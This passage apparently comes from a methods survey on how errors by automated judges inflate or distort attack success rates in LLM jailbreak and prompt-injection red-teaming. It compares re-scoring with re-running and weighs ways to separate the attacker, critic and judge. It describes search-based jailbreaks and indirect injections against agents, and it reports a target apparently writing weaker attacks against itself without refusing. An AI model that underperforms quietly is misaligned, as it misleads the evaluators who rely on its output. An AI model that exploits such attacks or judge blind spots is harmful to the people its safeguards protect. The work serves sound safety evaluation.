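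The formula also assumes a single verdict, but successful ATTCK-R conversations average about 4.5 turns, and a severe violation on any turn counts as a success. The team puts the chance of a false severe verdict at about 5% and concludes that about 95% of its reported successes are real. But that 5% applies to each verdict, so over 4.5 independent verdicts, a target that never fails would have about a 21% chance of being recorded as broken.

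### Stopping at the first accepted attempt

Many searches give the judge far more than four or five chances. They send one attempt after another and stop when the judge accepts one. If the target never fails and the judge's errors are independent, the chance of a false success within n attempts is

1 − (1 − a)ⁿ.

| Attempts | a = 0.1% | a = 1% | a = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 1% | 5% |
| 24 | 2% | 21% | 71% |
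| 100 | 10% | 63% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 63% | almost 100% | almost 100% |

The earlier formula fails here because the error rates for a whole search differ from those for a single verdict. With every attempt, the chance of a false success grows, while the chance of missing a vulnerable goal shrinks because the attacker can try again after the judge overlooks a success. With ATTCK-R's single-verdict error rates, the formula limits the observed ASR to 85%. If each search stops at the first accepted attempt, the observed ASR can easily reach 100%, and the formula would then give an impossible true ASR of 119%.

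The extra successes from a longer search may be mostly false. Suppose the target fails on one attempt in five for 40 out of 50 goals, and never fails for the other 10. The judge detects every real failure and has a false positive rate of 1%. After 24 attempts per goal, it will record about 42 successes, and after 300, it will record 49 or 50. The reported ASR rises from 84% to 99%, while the true ASR stays at 80%.

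Real judges' errors aren't independent. In the TAP experiments, searches against Llama-2-7B averaged 66 messages, so independent errors at GPT-4's false positive rate of 13% would have produced a false success in nearly every search, but only 2 out of 50 succeeded. GPT-4 presumably recognised that model's refusals reliably and made its mistakes on other kinds of reply.

An adaptive search can shift the error the other way. It builds on whatever the judge scores highly, so it may move from replies the judge classifies correctly to replies it misclassifies. Selection by score is enough to cause this judge hacking, even without reward leakage or any intention to deceive the judge. The figures in the table are therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit for a real search.

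### A reported success rate of 100%

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *REPRO*, report an attack success rate (ASR) of 100% against each of the 36 models they tested, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5-nano. In most runs, a compressed version of Mistral-7B writes the attacks. Qwen3-8B scores the target's replies, and its verdicts determine both when the search stops and the reported ASR. Qwen3-8B is also one of the 36 targets, so in that run it scores its own replies.

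Mistral is also partly a critic. It keeps, revises or rejects its own candidates before any reach the target, and ranks them if there are too many. Self-preference could therefore cause Mistral to lose good candidates at this stage, but only Qwen3-8B's mistakes can create a false success.

The search starts by sending the target 24 candidates. If Qwen3-8B accepts none of them, Mistral writes new ones based on the best so far. The search ends when Qwen3-8B accepts a candidate, when several restarts bring no progress, or when it reaches the round limit. Alotaibi and Ahmed recorded message counts for 211 searches against five targets. The median was 24, so more than half of the searches ended with the first batch. The average was 161 and the maximum was 5,589.

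If the critic wrongly counted 1% of failed attempts as successes, and these errors were independent, a target that never fails would have an 80% chance of at least one false success within 161 attempts. Even at a rate of 0.1%, a false success would be almost certain over 5,589 attempts. Most of REPRO's successes are probably real, because other methods also break many of these models easily. But with enough attempts, the same procedure could produce a success rate of nearly 100% against a very robust target, so the reported rate is weak evidence of how robust any of the 36 models is.

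In a separate experiment with a limit of 100 rounds, REPRO succeeded on 49 of 50 goals (98%) against Llama-3.3-70B. The paper attributes the one failure to the limit, since its main test had no limit and reached 100% on the same model, though on a different set of goals.

Alotaibi and Ahmed acknowledge most of this. They write that the judge's errors accumulate in the ASR instead of averaging out, because the search never returns to a goal it has marked as solved. They also note that their confidence interval for 50 successes out of 50, from 92.9% to 100%, accounts only for the choice of goals, not for the judge's mistakes or the chance of success within a fixed number of attempts. The results for other methods come from papers with different judges and budgets. PAIR, for example, was designed for about 20 messages per goal.

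The 36 results also aren't independent, because REPRO stores successful attacks and can use up to eight of them in the first batch for a later goal. An attack that Qwen3-8B wrongly accepted could become a starting point for other searches with the same judge.

### What re-scoring can catch

Alotaibi and Ahmed tested whether Qwen3-8B was too lenient by giving 365 stored replies to two other judges, GPT-4 and Mistral-Small-3.1-24B, with the same instructions. Five targets produced 165 of the replies on one benchmark, and GPT-4o-mini produced the other 200 on another. All three judges agreed on 80% of the replies. The table also gives **Cohen's κ**, which measures agreement beyond chance (0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement).

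| Judges | Same verdict | Only the first recorded a success | Only the second recorded a success | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B and GPT-4 | 305 | 54 | 6 | 0.67 |
| Qwen3-8B and Mistral | 333 | 23 | 9 | 0.81 |
| GPT-4 and Mistral | 309 | 11 | 45 | 0.69 |

The paper's own table shows that Qwen3-8B was the most lenient of the three, with 237 recorded successes against 223 for Mistral and 189 for GPT-4. The sampling supports the table, because the researchers aimed for 70% successes and 30% failures, and 237 is 65% of the sample. Yet the paper says that Qwen3-8B was the strictest and that either of the others would have raised the ASR. This error matters because Qwen3-8B's supposed strictness is the paper's main defence against the charge of an inflated ASR.

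GPT-4 rejected 54 of Qwen3-8B's 237 successes, or 23%. That doesn't make the correct ASR 77%, because GPT-4 may have been wrong about some of them, and if it had been the critic, the search would have continued after each rejection and might have found a real success. Only re-running the search with GPT-4 as the critic could show how often that would happen. Agreement among the three judges was also uneven, at only 61% on 33 replies from Grok 4.1, a newer target.

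In a second check, Alotaibi and Ahmed re-scored the successful attacks from two benchmarks with each benchmark's own judging prompt. The ASR was still 100%. They used the benchmarks' prompts but not the judge models the benchmarks specify, so this shows only that changing the instructions didn't change the verdicts.

Re-scoring accepted attacks with another automated judge is a weak check because the search has already selected replies that look like successes to a language model. If 30 of 100 accepted attacks are false successes, a second judge that makes unrelated mistakes, with a false positive rate of 10%, would reject 27 of them. A judge that repeats two-thirds of the first judge's mistakes would reject only 10, so the first judge would seem to have 90% precision when its real precision is 70%. Other studies of correlated errors have found that using a different company's model doesn't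 rule this out.

This check also can't find real successes that the judge rejected. These misses matter little when every goal counts as solved, but they can distort a comparison between two methods with lower success rates. People can still estimate the judge's precision fairly well by reading a random sample of the accepted attacks. Alotaibi and Ahmed say the most valuable addition to their work would be a check by a held-out judge, along with human labels.

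### A second judge on trained attacks

*All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful* (2026) compares two judges' scores for an attacker trained on scores from only one of them. In each training cycle of its method, IHO, the attacker writes candidate messages, the target replies, and a model called StrongREJECT scores the replies from 0 to 1 for harmfulness. Training then makes the attacker more likely to write messages like those that drew high-scoring replies.

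StrongREJECT scores also determine the main ASR, which counts a goal as a success if any of 512 attempts scores above 0.8. The researchers repeated the evaluation with the HarmBench classifier, which wasn't used in training. The table shows the ASR on 40 goals that the attacker hadn't trained on, before and after training.

| Target | StrongREJECT | HarmBench classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 53% → 90% | 90% → 100% |
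| Qwen2.5-7B | 68% → 97% | 95% → 97% |
| Qwen2.5-7B with a detector | 30% → 65% | 65% → 70% |
| Llama-3-8B | 50% → 80% | 88% → 88% |
| Circuit breakers | 25% → 72% | 50% → 60% |
| Circuit breakers with a detector | 20% → 57% | 30% → 35% |
| Latent adversarial training | 23% → 45% | 33% → 53% |
| Continuous adversarial training | 23% → 53% | 28% → 53% |

The last four targets are models retrained to resist attacks, one of them with an extra filter for harmful text. Across all eight targets, training raised the attack success rate by an average of 33 points according to StrongREJECT but only 10 according to the HarmBench classifier.

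Judge hacking can't explain the whole difference. The HarmBench classifier gave some untrained attacks an ASR of 90% or more, which left little room for improvement. StrongREJECT also gives higher scores to specific and convincing replies, while the HarmBench classifier in effect gives a yes or no. Training could therefore have made replies more harmful without adding many successes under the HarmBench classifier. The IHO team also reports a measure that has no cutoff and takes severity into account. On that measure, the average gain was 0.18 with StrongREJECT and 0.13 with the HarmBench classifier, a much smaller difference.

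The circuit-breaker model is the most suspicious case. Its ASR rose by 47 points according to one judge and 10 according to the other, and neither rate was near its maximum. The gap persists on the measure without a cutoff, where the gains were 0.22 and 0.05. The judges nearly agreed about the two models with adversarial training, so the attacker's improvement against those models seems real.

Changing the judge also changed which of two defences looked stronger. With StrongREJECT as the judge, the trained attacker's success rate was 57% against circuit breakers with a detector and 45% against latent adversarial training. With the HarmBench classifier, the rates were 35% and 53%.

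Before training, both judges scored these two targets within about one goal of each other. The reversal appeared only after the attacker had learned from StrongREJECT, as one would expect if it was exploiting that judge's mistakes more on one target than on the other. But the leads were only five and seven goals out of 40, so chance may explain part of the reversal.

In theory, using one judge for every target keeps the ranking correct if its error rates are the same for all of them. Every gap in true ASR is then multiplied by 1 − a − b, where a is the judge's false positive rate and b is its false negative rate. ATTCK-R relies on this argument to compare its method with others. But a judge may make more mistakes on one target's replies, or on one method's. Suppose b is 15% for two targets. The first has a true ASR of 30% and a false positive rate of 5%, and the second has a true ASR of 25%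 and a false positive rate of 20%. The observed rates are 29% and 36%, so the more robust target looks weaker.

### How accurate judges are on flagged replies

In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026) measured how judges' errors vary between targets and attacks. They ran five attack methods against four open models on 100 goals. Human annotators rated replies from 1 (clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and the researchers counted ratings of 3 or higher as harmful. To save effort, the annotators saw only replies that StrongREJECT had flagged.

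The paper gives the number of labels as 6,642 in some places and 6,442 in another. The first figure is probably right, because it is the sum of the two batches, 2,370 and 4,272. The paper also reports that 1,437 replies (78%) were harmful and 5,205 (22%) were harmless, but 1,437 is 22% of 6,642. The counts seem more reliable than the percentages, because the paper says that the number of replies falls as the harm rating rises. If the counts are right, fewer than a quarter of the replies that StrongREJECT flagged were harmful.

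Four other judges did only slightly better than guessing, on average, on a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies. The HarmBench classifier, for example, correctly classified 45% of Llama-3.1-8B's replies to unmodified requests and 58% of Gemma-27B's. Averaging several judges' scores didn't solve the problem, and on some goals nearly all the judges agreed on the wrong answer.

These near-chance results come from a hard sample. It left out everything that StrongREJECT had classified as safe, including most plain refusals, which are easy to judge. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) tested the same HarmBench classifier on a more ordinary sample of 596 replies, each labeled by three people, and the classifier agreed with the majority 90% of the time. That sample was the classifier's own validation set, which may have raised its score. But a search reports only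 replies that a judge has flagged, so the harder sample is closer to the replies that determine a reported ASR.

Schwinn and colleagues also sorted the attacks by how much they depend on a judge. One method optimises its attacks directly on a judge's scores. Another, Best-of-N, tries up to 10,000 times per goal, which gives the judge many chances to make a mistake. The paper places PAIR in the group that works without feedback from a judge, although it has just said that PAIR uses such feedback to refine its attacks. PAIR's results therefore shouldn't serve as a baseline free of judge hacking.

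The human annotators rated replies from later in the attacks no more harmful than earlier ones. This suggests that optimisation mainly helped the attacks get past refusals. These ratings are weak evidence about failed attempts, though, because the annotators saw only flagged replies at every stage.

### Correcting for precision, and what that misses

The simplest correction is to multiply the observed ASR by the judge's precision. In one comparison by Schwinn and colleagues, Best-of-N had the highest ASR before this correction and the lowest after it. Precision is easier to measure than the two error rates, because people need to read only the recorded successes.

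Gao's results show where the correction works. He tested the HarmBench classifier and three small open models given a judging prompt. Human labelers rated about 45% of the 596 replies harmful. The last two columns in the table are calculated from his published figures.

| Judge | Precision | Recall | Share it calls harmful | Share after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 83.5% | 97.4% | 53% | 44% |
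| Phi-3.5-mini | 81.0% | 64.8% | 36% | 29% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 94.0% | 17.4% | 8% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 88.9% | 5.9% | 3% | 3% |

The correction works well for the HarmBench classifier, which rarely misses a harmful reply. It makes the other results slightly worse, because their main problem is low recall. The reason is that

observed ASR × precision = true ASR × recall.

Both sides equal the share of replies that are harmful and that the judge recorded as harmful. The correction removes false successes but doesn't restore real successes the judge missed. These results are weak evidence about stronger judges. Gao also didn't tune the prompts, which may have lowered recall.

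The full formula with a and b would also correct for missed successes, but it becomes unstable when a judge misses many of them. For Qwen2.5-7B, 1 − a − b is only about 0.165, so a one-point error in the observed ASR becomes an error of about six points in the estimate.

Precision also falls as the target becomes more robust, as the figures for ATTCK-R's judge show. Testers who measure precision on a weak target and use it to correct the success rate on a robust one will remove far too few false successes. Gao therefore recommends measuring precision and recall on a labelled sample of the same data.

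For searches with many attempts, Schwinn and colleagues recommend collecting several accepted replies per goal instead of stopping at the first. If each has a probability p of being real, and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one of K replies is real is

1 − (1 − p)ᴷ.

With a precision of 22%, a goal with one accepted reply has a 22% chance of a real success, a goal with five has a 71% chance, and a goal with ten has a 92% chance. Multiplying the ASR by precision assumes one accepted reply per goal, so it underestimates the success rate of an attack that produced several. The IHO team instead calculates this chance for each goal and averages the results.

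That method can overestimate the ASR, because precision usually varies between goals. Suppose every accepted reply is a real success on half of the goals and a false positive on the other half. The average precision is 50%, so with five accepted replies per goal, the formula gives a corrected ASR of 97%. The true ASR is 50%, and collecting more replies would bring the estimate closer to 100%. To detect this, people need to read accepted replies from each goal, not just a random sample from the whole run.

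Schwinn and colleagues also propose choosing goals that are easier to judge. Keeping only the 41 goals that judges assessed most accurately raised their average accuracy to 70%. This makes the ASR more trustworthy but excludes the harms that are hardest for judges to recognise.

The IHO team's human check shows how large the distortion can be even without training on the judge's scores. The untrained version of its attacker made 128 attempts per goal against the circuit-breaker model, and StrongREJECT flagged only 65 replies. One of the researchers labelled all 65 without knowing which attack or target each came from. The ASR was 36.7% according to StrongREJECT but 11.7% according to the human labels. Judge hacking through training can't explain the difference, since this attacker was untrained, but occasional judge mistakes over 128 attempts per goal can.

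## What changes when attacker and critic are separated

There are two ways to check whether a shared model distorted a search. Re-scoring gives another judge the stored attacks and replies, then compares its verdicts with the original ones. Re-running repeats the search with a different critic and compares what the two searches found. Re-scoring takes much less compute because it doesn't query the target again, but it tests only verdicts on attacks that already exist.

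Suppose one model is both attacker and critic in a search over 50 goals and succeeds on 10. A second judge then scores every stored attack and agrees with the first model each time. A search with a better critic might still have succeeded on 18 of the same goals.

Re-running the search with a separate critic can show what difference the separation makes, but chance also affects the result because the attacker and target usually produce different text each time, even with the same critic. If every goal has a 40% chance of success, the success rates of two runs of 50 goals will differ by at least 10 percentage points about a third of the time. Testers therefore need to repeat the search several times with each critic. They also need to use the same final judge throughout, or a difference in judging could be mistaken for a difference in the search.

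### A second judge for an all-Haiku run

The original AgentRedBench run covered 96 scenarios, with Claude Haiku 4.5 as attacker, target, critic and final judge. As a check, Dingeto and Leeney then had GPT-5.4 re-score all 178 stored attempts. Both judges rated each attempt "success", "partial" (the attack had some effect but missed part of its goal) or "fail".

| Haiku's verdict | GPT-5.4: success | GPT-5.4: partial | GPT-5.4: fail | Total |
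|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 60 | 3 | 2 | 65 |
| Partial | 2 | 24 | 1 | 27 |
| Fail | 0 | 11 | 75 | 86 |
| Total | 62 | 38 | 78 | 178 |

The benchmark's attack success rate (ASR) counts partial successes as harm. Under that rule, GPT-5.4 and Haiku agreed on 92.1% of attempts, with a Cohen's κ of 0.84. GPT-5.4 found harm in more attempts than Haiku did (100 versus 92), so Dingeto and Leeney conclude that Haiku's several roles did not inflate the ASR.

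The direction of the difference depends on whether partial verdicts count. GPT-5.4 called all 11 of its extra cases partial, and if only full successes count, Haiku recorded 65 and GPT-5.4 62. Even the 11-to-3 split on harm could be chance, because a split at least that uneven would occur about 6% of the time if each disagreement were equally likely to go either way. The table is good evidence that the verdicts were not greatly inflated, but weak evidence of a bias in the other direction.

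Haiku was both attacker and target, so self-preference could also lead it to count too many attacks as successful or to overlook harm in the target's responses. These errors could partly cancel out. The 11 attempts that only GPT-5.4 judged harmful are consistent with the second error.

GPT-5.4 may also flag harm more readily than Haiku no matter who wrote the attack. Distinguishing a judge's general strictness from favouritism requires several attackers. In Tang and colleagues' crime simulation, four judges scored the same 374 turns from eight attackers. The judges' average scores ranged from 71% to 87%. Doubao-1.6 scored its own moves 3.3 points above its average, while the other three judges scored those moves 4.1 points above theirs. Doubao therefore showed no self-preference, but it was the only model tested as both attacker and judge.

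Dingeto and Leeney had no human labels, so they couldn't tell which judge was right when the two disagreed. Wan and colleagues had human labels when they compared Llama-2 and Llama-3 under one attack. The HarmBench classifier rated Llama-2 as more vulnerable (4.4% against 1.9% for Llama-3), while OpenAI's moderation tool rated it as less vulnerable (3.5% against 7.7%). The human labels showed no clear difference (4.2% against 5.0%). The tools disagreed because the classifier missed 16 of the 26 attacks on Llama-3 that humans labeled successful, mostly ones where the reply contained misinformation, and the moderation tool flagged 34 failed attacks on the same model, nearly all of which the model had refused.

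Haiku also influenced which scenarios were in the benchmark. Dingeto and Leeney started with 1,731 candidates and kept only those that had produced at least one success or partial success with Haiku. They therefore treat the ASRs as upper bounds and rely on the ranking of the targets. But this selection probably raises Haiku's ASR more than the other targets', so its rank is also doubtful. Some of the gap between Haiku's ASR (79.5%) and Claude Sonnet 4.6's (32.1%) may come from the selection. If Haiku was also the judge during selection, the benchmark will also lack scenarios whose successes it missed, and GPT-5.4 could not correct those errors.

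### How much the critic could steer

Most AgentRedBench searches are too short for the critic to have much influence. Across the eight targets, 64.8% of successful attacks worked on the first attempt, before the attacker had received any feedback. Dingeto and Leeney also ran the 96 scenarios under three conditions, with Haiku as target and judge each time:

- One attempt succeeded on 53 scenarios (55.2%).
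- Up to three attempts with the same attack succeeded on 66 (68.8%).
- Up to three attempts, rewritten after the judge's feedback, succeeded on 74 (77.1%).

Repetition alone therefore added 13 scenarios, and feedback added another 8. The confidence interval for the effect of feedback runs from −4 to +21 percentage points, so the benefit isn't certain. Haiku both wrote the feedback and judged the results, so some of the 8 could reflect a better fit to how Haiku judges. Even if the whole gain were real, the critic could do far more good or harm in a search with dozens of rounds.

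In the paper's appendix on other attackers, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3 Flash wrote new attacks for the same 96 scenarios against the same target. This is close to a useful re-run, but Dingeto and Leeney report only how many of these attacks their filter detected, not how many succeeded. The filter, which was trained on attacks by Haiku and Sonnet, caught 99.2% of those models' attacks in a separate test, but only 85.5% of GPT-5.4-mini's and 90.0% of Gemini's. Changing the attacker seems to change the attacks noticeably, but these results don't show what effect a different critic would have.

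### When re-scoring removes most successes

*A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) had a much less reassuring result. A fast scorer guided each search and decided when to stop it. Five judges from different companies then re-scored every attack the scorer had flagged as a success, and an attack counted only if at least four agreed that it had succeeded. The table shows the share of flagged attacks that the judges confirmed for three attack methods.

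| Target | TAP | PAP | PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 59.9% | 54.1% | 29.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 54.4% | 55.2% | 15.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 93.8% | 71.8% | Not given |

The contrast with AgentRedBench is partly due to design. The five judges read only attacks that the scorer had already accepted, so they could only lower the number of successes. Requiring four votes out of five also made the test strict. In AgentRedBench, GPT-5.4 re-scored Haiku's failures as well. Its task was probably easier too, because every AgentRedBench scenario names a specific sign of success, such as an email address or a link.

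The survival rates vary too much for a single correction. With TAP, 54.4% of flagged attacks survived on one target and 93.8% on another. The five judges' verdicts also don't show what the searches would have found if the scorer hadn't stopped them at false successes. Alotaibi and Ahmed acknowledge a related limit of their own re-scoring, which can find false positives but can't bound their rate in a search that the same judge steered.

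### Taking the choice of branches away from the attacker

Petri's auditor both writes the messages and decides when to roll a conversation back. Jao and Lampinen (2026), in *Value Probes*, left the writing to the auditor but gave the choice of branches to a separate estimator. They used **beam search**, which keeps a fixed number of conversations open and prunes them after every turn:

1. The auditor, Claude Sonnet 4.6, proposes two new messages for each of four open conversations.
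2. The target answers all eight.
3. The estimator ranks the eight results.
4. The search keeps the best four and deletes the rest.

After 12 turns, the target has written 96 replies. The researchers tried four ways to choose the survivors. One was a random draw, and in another, Claude Opus 4.8 predicted how strongly the target would show the unwanted behaviour in the coming turns. The other two used **value probes**, simple formulas that make the same prediction from the target's activations, the internal numbers it computes while processing a conversation.

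The training target for a probe on a conversation without branches is

V = r + 0.9 × V(next),

where r is a judge's score for the current exchange, from 0 to 1, and V(next) is the value of the exchange after it. If three exchanges score 0, 0 and 1 and the conversation then ends, their values are 0.81, 0.9 and 1. The first exchange gets credit for what it led to, even though the target hadn't yet done anything wrong. Where a conversation branches, the "expected" probe learns from the average value of the next exchanges and the "max" probe from the highest.

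The targets were three sizes of Gemma 3, Google's open model. Each method ran 10 audits on each of 18 behaviours, such as blackmail and flattery. Sonnet 4.6 scored every exchange, and each audit's result was its highest score. The table gives the averages.

| Who chooses the branches | Gemma 3 4B | Gemma 3 12B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The auditor itself, in Petri | 0.51 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
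| Random draw | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Expected value probe | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| Max value probe | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

A random draw beat the auditor's own choices by 0.15 to 0.24, and all three differences were statistically significant. But the random search keeps four conversations open while Petri follows one, so the comparison changes the breadth of the search as well as who chooses, and it doesn't prove that the auditor's judgement is worse than chance. Separating these effects would require a beam search in which Sonnet 4.6 ranks the branches it wrote. Comparing that search with the Opus version would change only the node critic, but the study doesn't include this comparison.

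Most of the improvement came without any ranking. At 12B, beam search with Opus scored 0.24 above Petri, and random selection accounted for 0.15 of that. The probes added 0.06 to 0.10 to the random result at every size. Opus also helped on the two smaller targets, but at 27B it added only 0.04, with a margin of error of 0.07, and it needed 288 extra calls per audit. This agrees with TAP's results, where removing nearly all the ranking made no measurable difference.

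### Who measured the improvement

Jao and Lampinen gave Petri the same budget of auditor and target tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes) as beam search. Extra tokens for those two models therefore can't explain the result, but Opus's ranking calls were not included in the budget. The result was also the highest of many scores, and the highest score tends to overstate quality more when there are more scores to choose from. The beam searches all produced the same number of exchanges, so this shouldn't distort comparisons between them. It could distort the comparison with Petri if an audit with the same token budget contained more or fewer exchanges.

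Sonnet 4.6 was both the auditor and the final judge. It wrote the messages in every condition, so any constant bonus it gave its own messages would cancel out when conditions are compared. But the probes were trained on a language model's scores. If Sonnet gave those scores, the probes were trained to predict the final judge's scores and Opus was not, which could explain why the probes outperformed Opus at 27B.

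A further experiment makes it less likely that the probes merely fit Sonnet's judgments. On the newer Gemma 4 31B, with Opus as the final judge, probes trained on audits of the small Gemma 3 4B scored 0.79, against 0.68 for random selection. The improvement held with a different judge, though one from the same company. The experiment also shows that testers can train this kind of critic before they audit a new model, by running the old conversations through the new model to get its activations and reusing the old scores.

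Replacing a language model with a probe doesn't guarantee a neutral critic. In earlier tests, Jao and Lampinen trained probes to tell replies that showed a behaviour from replies that didn't. When a separate model had written the contrasting replies, the probes scored 0.94 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On pairs of replies made in other ways, they averaged 0.51. The probes had apparently learned to recognise the separate model's style instead of the behaviour.

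### A critic inside the target's session

A value probe uses information that is unavailable to an outside judge. Kang and colleagues gave their critic some of the same advantage by asking the target to explain why an attack had failed, in the same session and right after the failure. A program then checked the state of the simulated environment to decide whether later attacks succeeded, so a reply that only sounded compliant did not count. These attacks could be direct, with the attacker giving the agent instructions, or indirect, with the attacker planting instructions in material that the agent reads.

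| Who explains the failure | Who writes the next attack | Direct ASR | Indirect ASR | Overall ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate session | Separate session | 73.1% | 49.4% | 57.3% |
| Target's session | Separate session | 76.0% | 56.8% | 63.2% |
| Target's session | Target's session | 53.7% | 42.8% | 46.2% |

Moving the explanation into the target's session raised the overall attack success rate by 5.9 points. The gain was larger for indirect attacks, where the cause of a failure may lie in a document or tool result that an outside critic knows little about. All roles in each comparison used the same model, so a more capable critic can't explain the gain.

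To find out what made the target's explanations useful, Kang and colleagues removed the target's reasoning from its session and kept the rest of the history. A separate session still wrote the attacks.

| Target | Type of attack | ASR with reasoning | ASR without reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Direct | 42% | 25% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Indirect | 31% | 17% |
| GPT-5.1 | Direct | 71% | 65% |
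| GPT-5.1 | Indirect | 82% | 67% |

The drops suggest that the information in the session matters, not just that the target is explaining itself. If so, an outside critic given the same reasoning might do equally well. Kang and colleagues didn't test this, and they don't specify what record their outside critic received. The drops aren't directly comparable with the 5.9-point gain, because this test seems to have used different tasks. With the same agent software, GPT-5.1's indirect ASR with full context was 82% here but 66.1% in the main test.

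### When the target also writes the attacks

The score fell 17 points when the target wrote the next attack. Refusals occurred in 47.8% of tasks, up from 13.9%, and in 33.0% of individual steps, up from 10.1%.

Refusals explain only part of the loss. GPT-5.1 ran in two agent frameworks, which connect a model to its tools. In OpenClaw, refusals rose from almost none to 84% of tasks, and the direct ASR fell from 86.2% to 56.7%. In OpenAI's Agents SDK, only 3.6% of tasks had a refusal, yet the direct ASR fell from 85.5% to 60.6%. Kang and colleagues think the target wrote weaker attacks there without openly refusing, though they don't claim it did so on purpose.

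Some tasks also succeeded despite a recorded refusal. In OpenClaw, the ASR was at least 42% for both types of attack and the refusal rate was 84%, so at least a quarter of the tasks must have had both a refusal and a success.

This experiment shows what re-scoring misses. Every verdict behind the 46.2% could be correct, and a second judge would then confirm the figure. Only repeating the search with another session as the attacker revealed that the agents failed more often than that.

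The last two rows of the main table put the attacker and the critic in separate conversations, but both roles still use the same model. When the two shared a session, the target was in it too, and the damage seems to have come from refusals and weak drafts. The critic never scored nodes or chose between them, so the study can't show whether a model acting as both attacker and critic picks the wrong ones.

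Kang and colleagues repeated the comparison with GPT-5.5 on a selected subset of tasks.

| Framework and type of attack | Both roles outside the target's session | Target explains, separate attacker writes | Target does both |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Agents SDK, direct | 56.0% | 63.0% | 59.3% |
| OpenAI Agents SDK, indirect | 37.8% | 42.8% | 36.2% |
| OpenClaw, direct | 57.4% | 64.7% | 62.3% |
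| OpenClaw, indirect | 41.3% | 52.6% | 42.0% |

The paper says the three arrangements stayed in the same order, but only the best one kept its place. In three of the four rows, letting the target act as both attacker and critic worked better than keeping both roles outside its session. The loss from letting the target write the attacks also shrank to between 2.4 and 10.6 points. GPT-5.5 may be more willing to write attacks against itself, or the selected tasks may have made the difference smaller.

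The paper gives no error bars, task counts or limit on attempts, which makes its smaller comparisons hard to judge. The target's explanations helped most on direct attacks in the Workflow domain, where the ASR rose from 44.4% to 66.7%. Those rates match 4 and 6 successes out of 9, so the gain could come from as few as nine tasks. The detailed results for Workflow are also identical to those for the Telecom domain, so at least one of the tables must be wrong.

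### Changing only the critic's model

The most direct test would start with one model as both attacker and critic, replace only the critic with a different but equally capable model, and measure the results with a held-out judge. No published red-teaming study appears to have done this. Replacing the critic in TAP changed the attack success rate greatly, but the attacker was always Vicuna-13B, which was never used as the critic.

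Padmakumar and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of separation when they trained an attacker with either Qwen3-8B or the target as critic. The attacker itself started from Qwen3-8B, so using a Gemma or Mixtral target as critic made the two models unrelated. Both critics used the same five yes-or-no questions for each goal, which a much larger Qwen model had written. Results were generally better with the target as critic, but it was also larger than Qwen3-8B and was judging its own replies, so the improvement can't be credited to its independence from the attacker.

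*Refusal Is Not Robustness* (2026) made a narrower change to TAP. It replaced the judge's score for pruning candidates with BCA, a measure that captures information about how the target is likely to continue its reply, but still used a judge to score the outcome. It ran each method 120 times on each of four targets. One measure of success counted a run if the outcome judge gave any attack in the tree 10 out of 10, even if the search returned a different attack, which separates whether the search found a successful attack from whether it identified that attack as successful.

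By that measure, the two versions of TAP had similar success rates, with BCA ahead on three of the four targets. They also tended to find different failures, so a new critic can change what testers learn about a target even when the ASR barely changes. The comparison doesn't show that either score guided the search well, because a random ranking might have done about as well. In one of Jao and Lampinen's tests, it nearly did. *NonTextual Target Attack* (2025) also reports little change in ASR across four scoring models, but most of its rates were at least 95%, which left little room for a difference.

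Outside red-teaming, *Prompt Codebooks* (2026) changed only the critic while improving the instructions for Llama-3.1-8B. The table shows the average score on six benchmarks. The last figure is calculated from the reported drop.

| Critic | Average score |
|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained during the search | 49.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 46.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, not trained | 45.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 39.9 |

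The shared model did best here. Replacing it with a model of the same size from another family lowered performance by 2.9 points, while replacing it with a smaller model from the same family lowered it by 9.5. The parallel with red-teaming is loose, because the critic shared its weights with the model carrying out the instructions, which is more like a target than an attacker. Still, the larger drop with the smaller model suggests that replacing a capable shared critic with a weaker independent one could make a search worse.

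## How to separate the roles and measure the remaining bias

Testers can separate the critic from the attacker to different degrees, from running the same model in a fresh conversation (the least separation) to having people read the results (the most). They can also combine options, for example by using a critic that needs little compute for the search and a more independent final judge.

| Who or what scores | What this removes | What remains | Main cost |
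|---|---|---|---|
| The same model in a fresh conversation | Effects of a shared history | Self-preference, shared gaps in knowledge, refusals | Sending the text to the model again |
| Another model of the same family | Quirks of one particular model | Preference for the family's text, many shared mistakes | A second model to run and check |
| A model of another family | Most preference for the attacker's own text | Mistakes common to many models | A second supplier, and perhaps a weaker critic |
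| A trained classifier | Most refusals to score | Errors on replies unlike its training data | Labelled examples to train and test it |
| A check of the environment's state | Misreadings of the target's wording | Harms the check doesn't cover, badly written rules | A simulated environment and a check for every goal |
| A human-labelled sample | Mistakes that only models make | Human mistakes, sampling error | Many hours of reading |

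### What each step leaves behind

Starting a fresh conversation takes almost no effort, and it was enough to prevent inflated scores in Pan and colleagues' essay experiment. Wahi separated the roles further while still using a single model family. Each helper model started every iteration with a fresh context, had no tools and did only one job. One diagnosed failures but could not write new instructions, which kept it from tailoring the diagnosis to an edit of its own. Another wrote the edits but could not apply them. A mechanical check could reject an edit that the judge had approved, and the judge could not overrule the check. Wahi's field report has no controlled comparison, so it doesn't show how much each restriction helped.

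Switching to a sibling model still leaves some bias. *Play Favorites* (2025) and Pombal and colleagues both found that judges favour models from their own family. *CompanionBench* (2026), a test of AI companions, found that GPT-5.1 as judge favoured OpenAI's models. The preference persisted in English and Chinese after the researchers removed GPT-5.1's conversations from the comparison.

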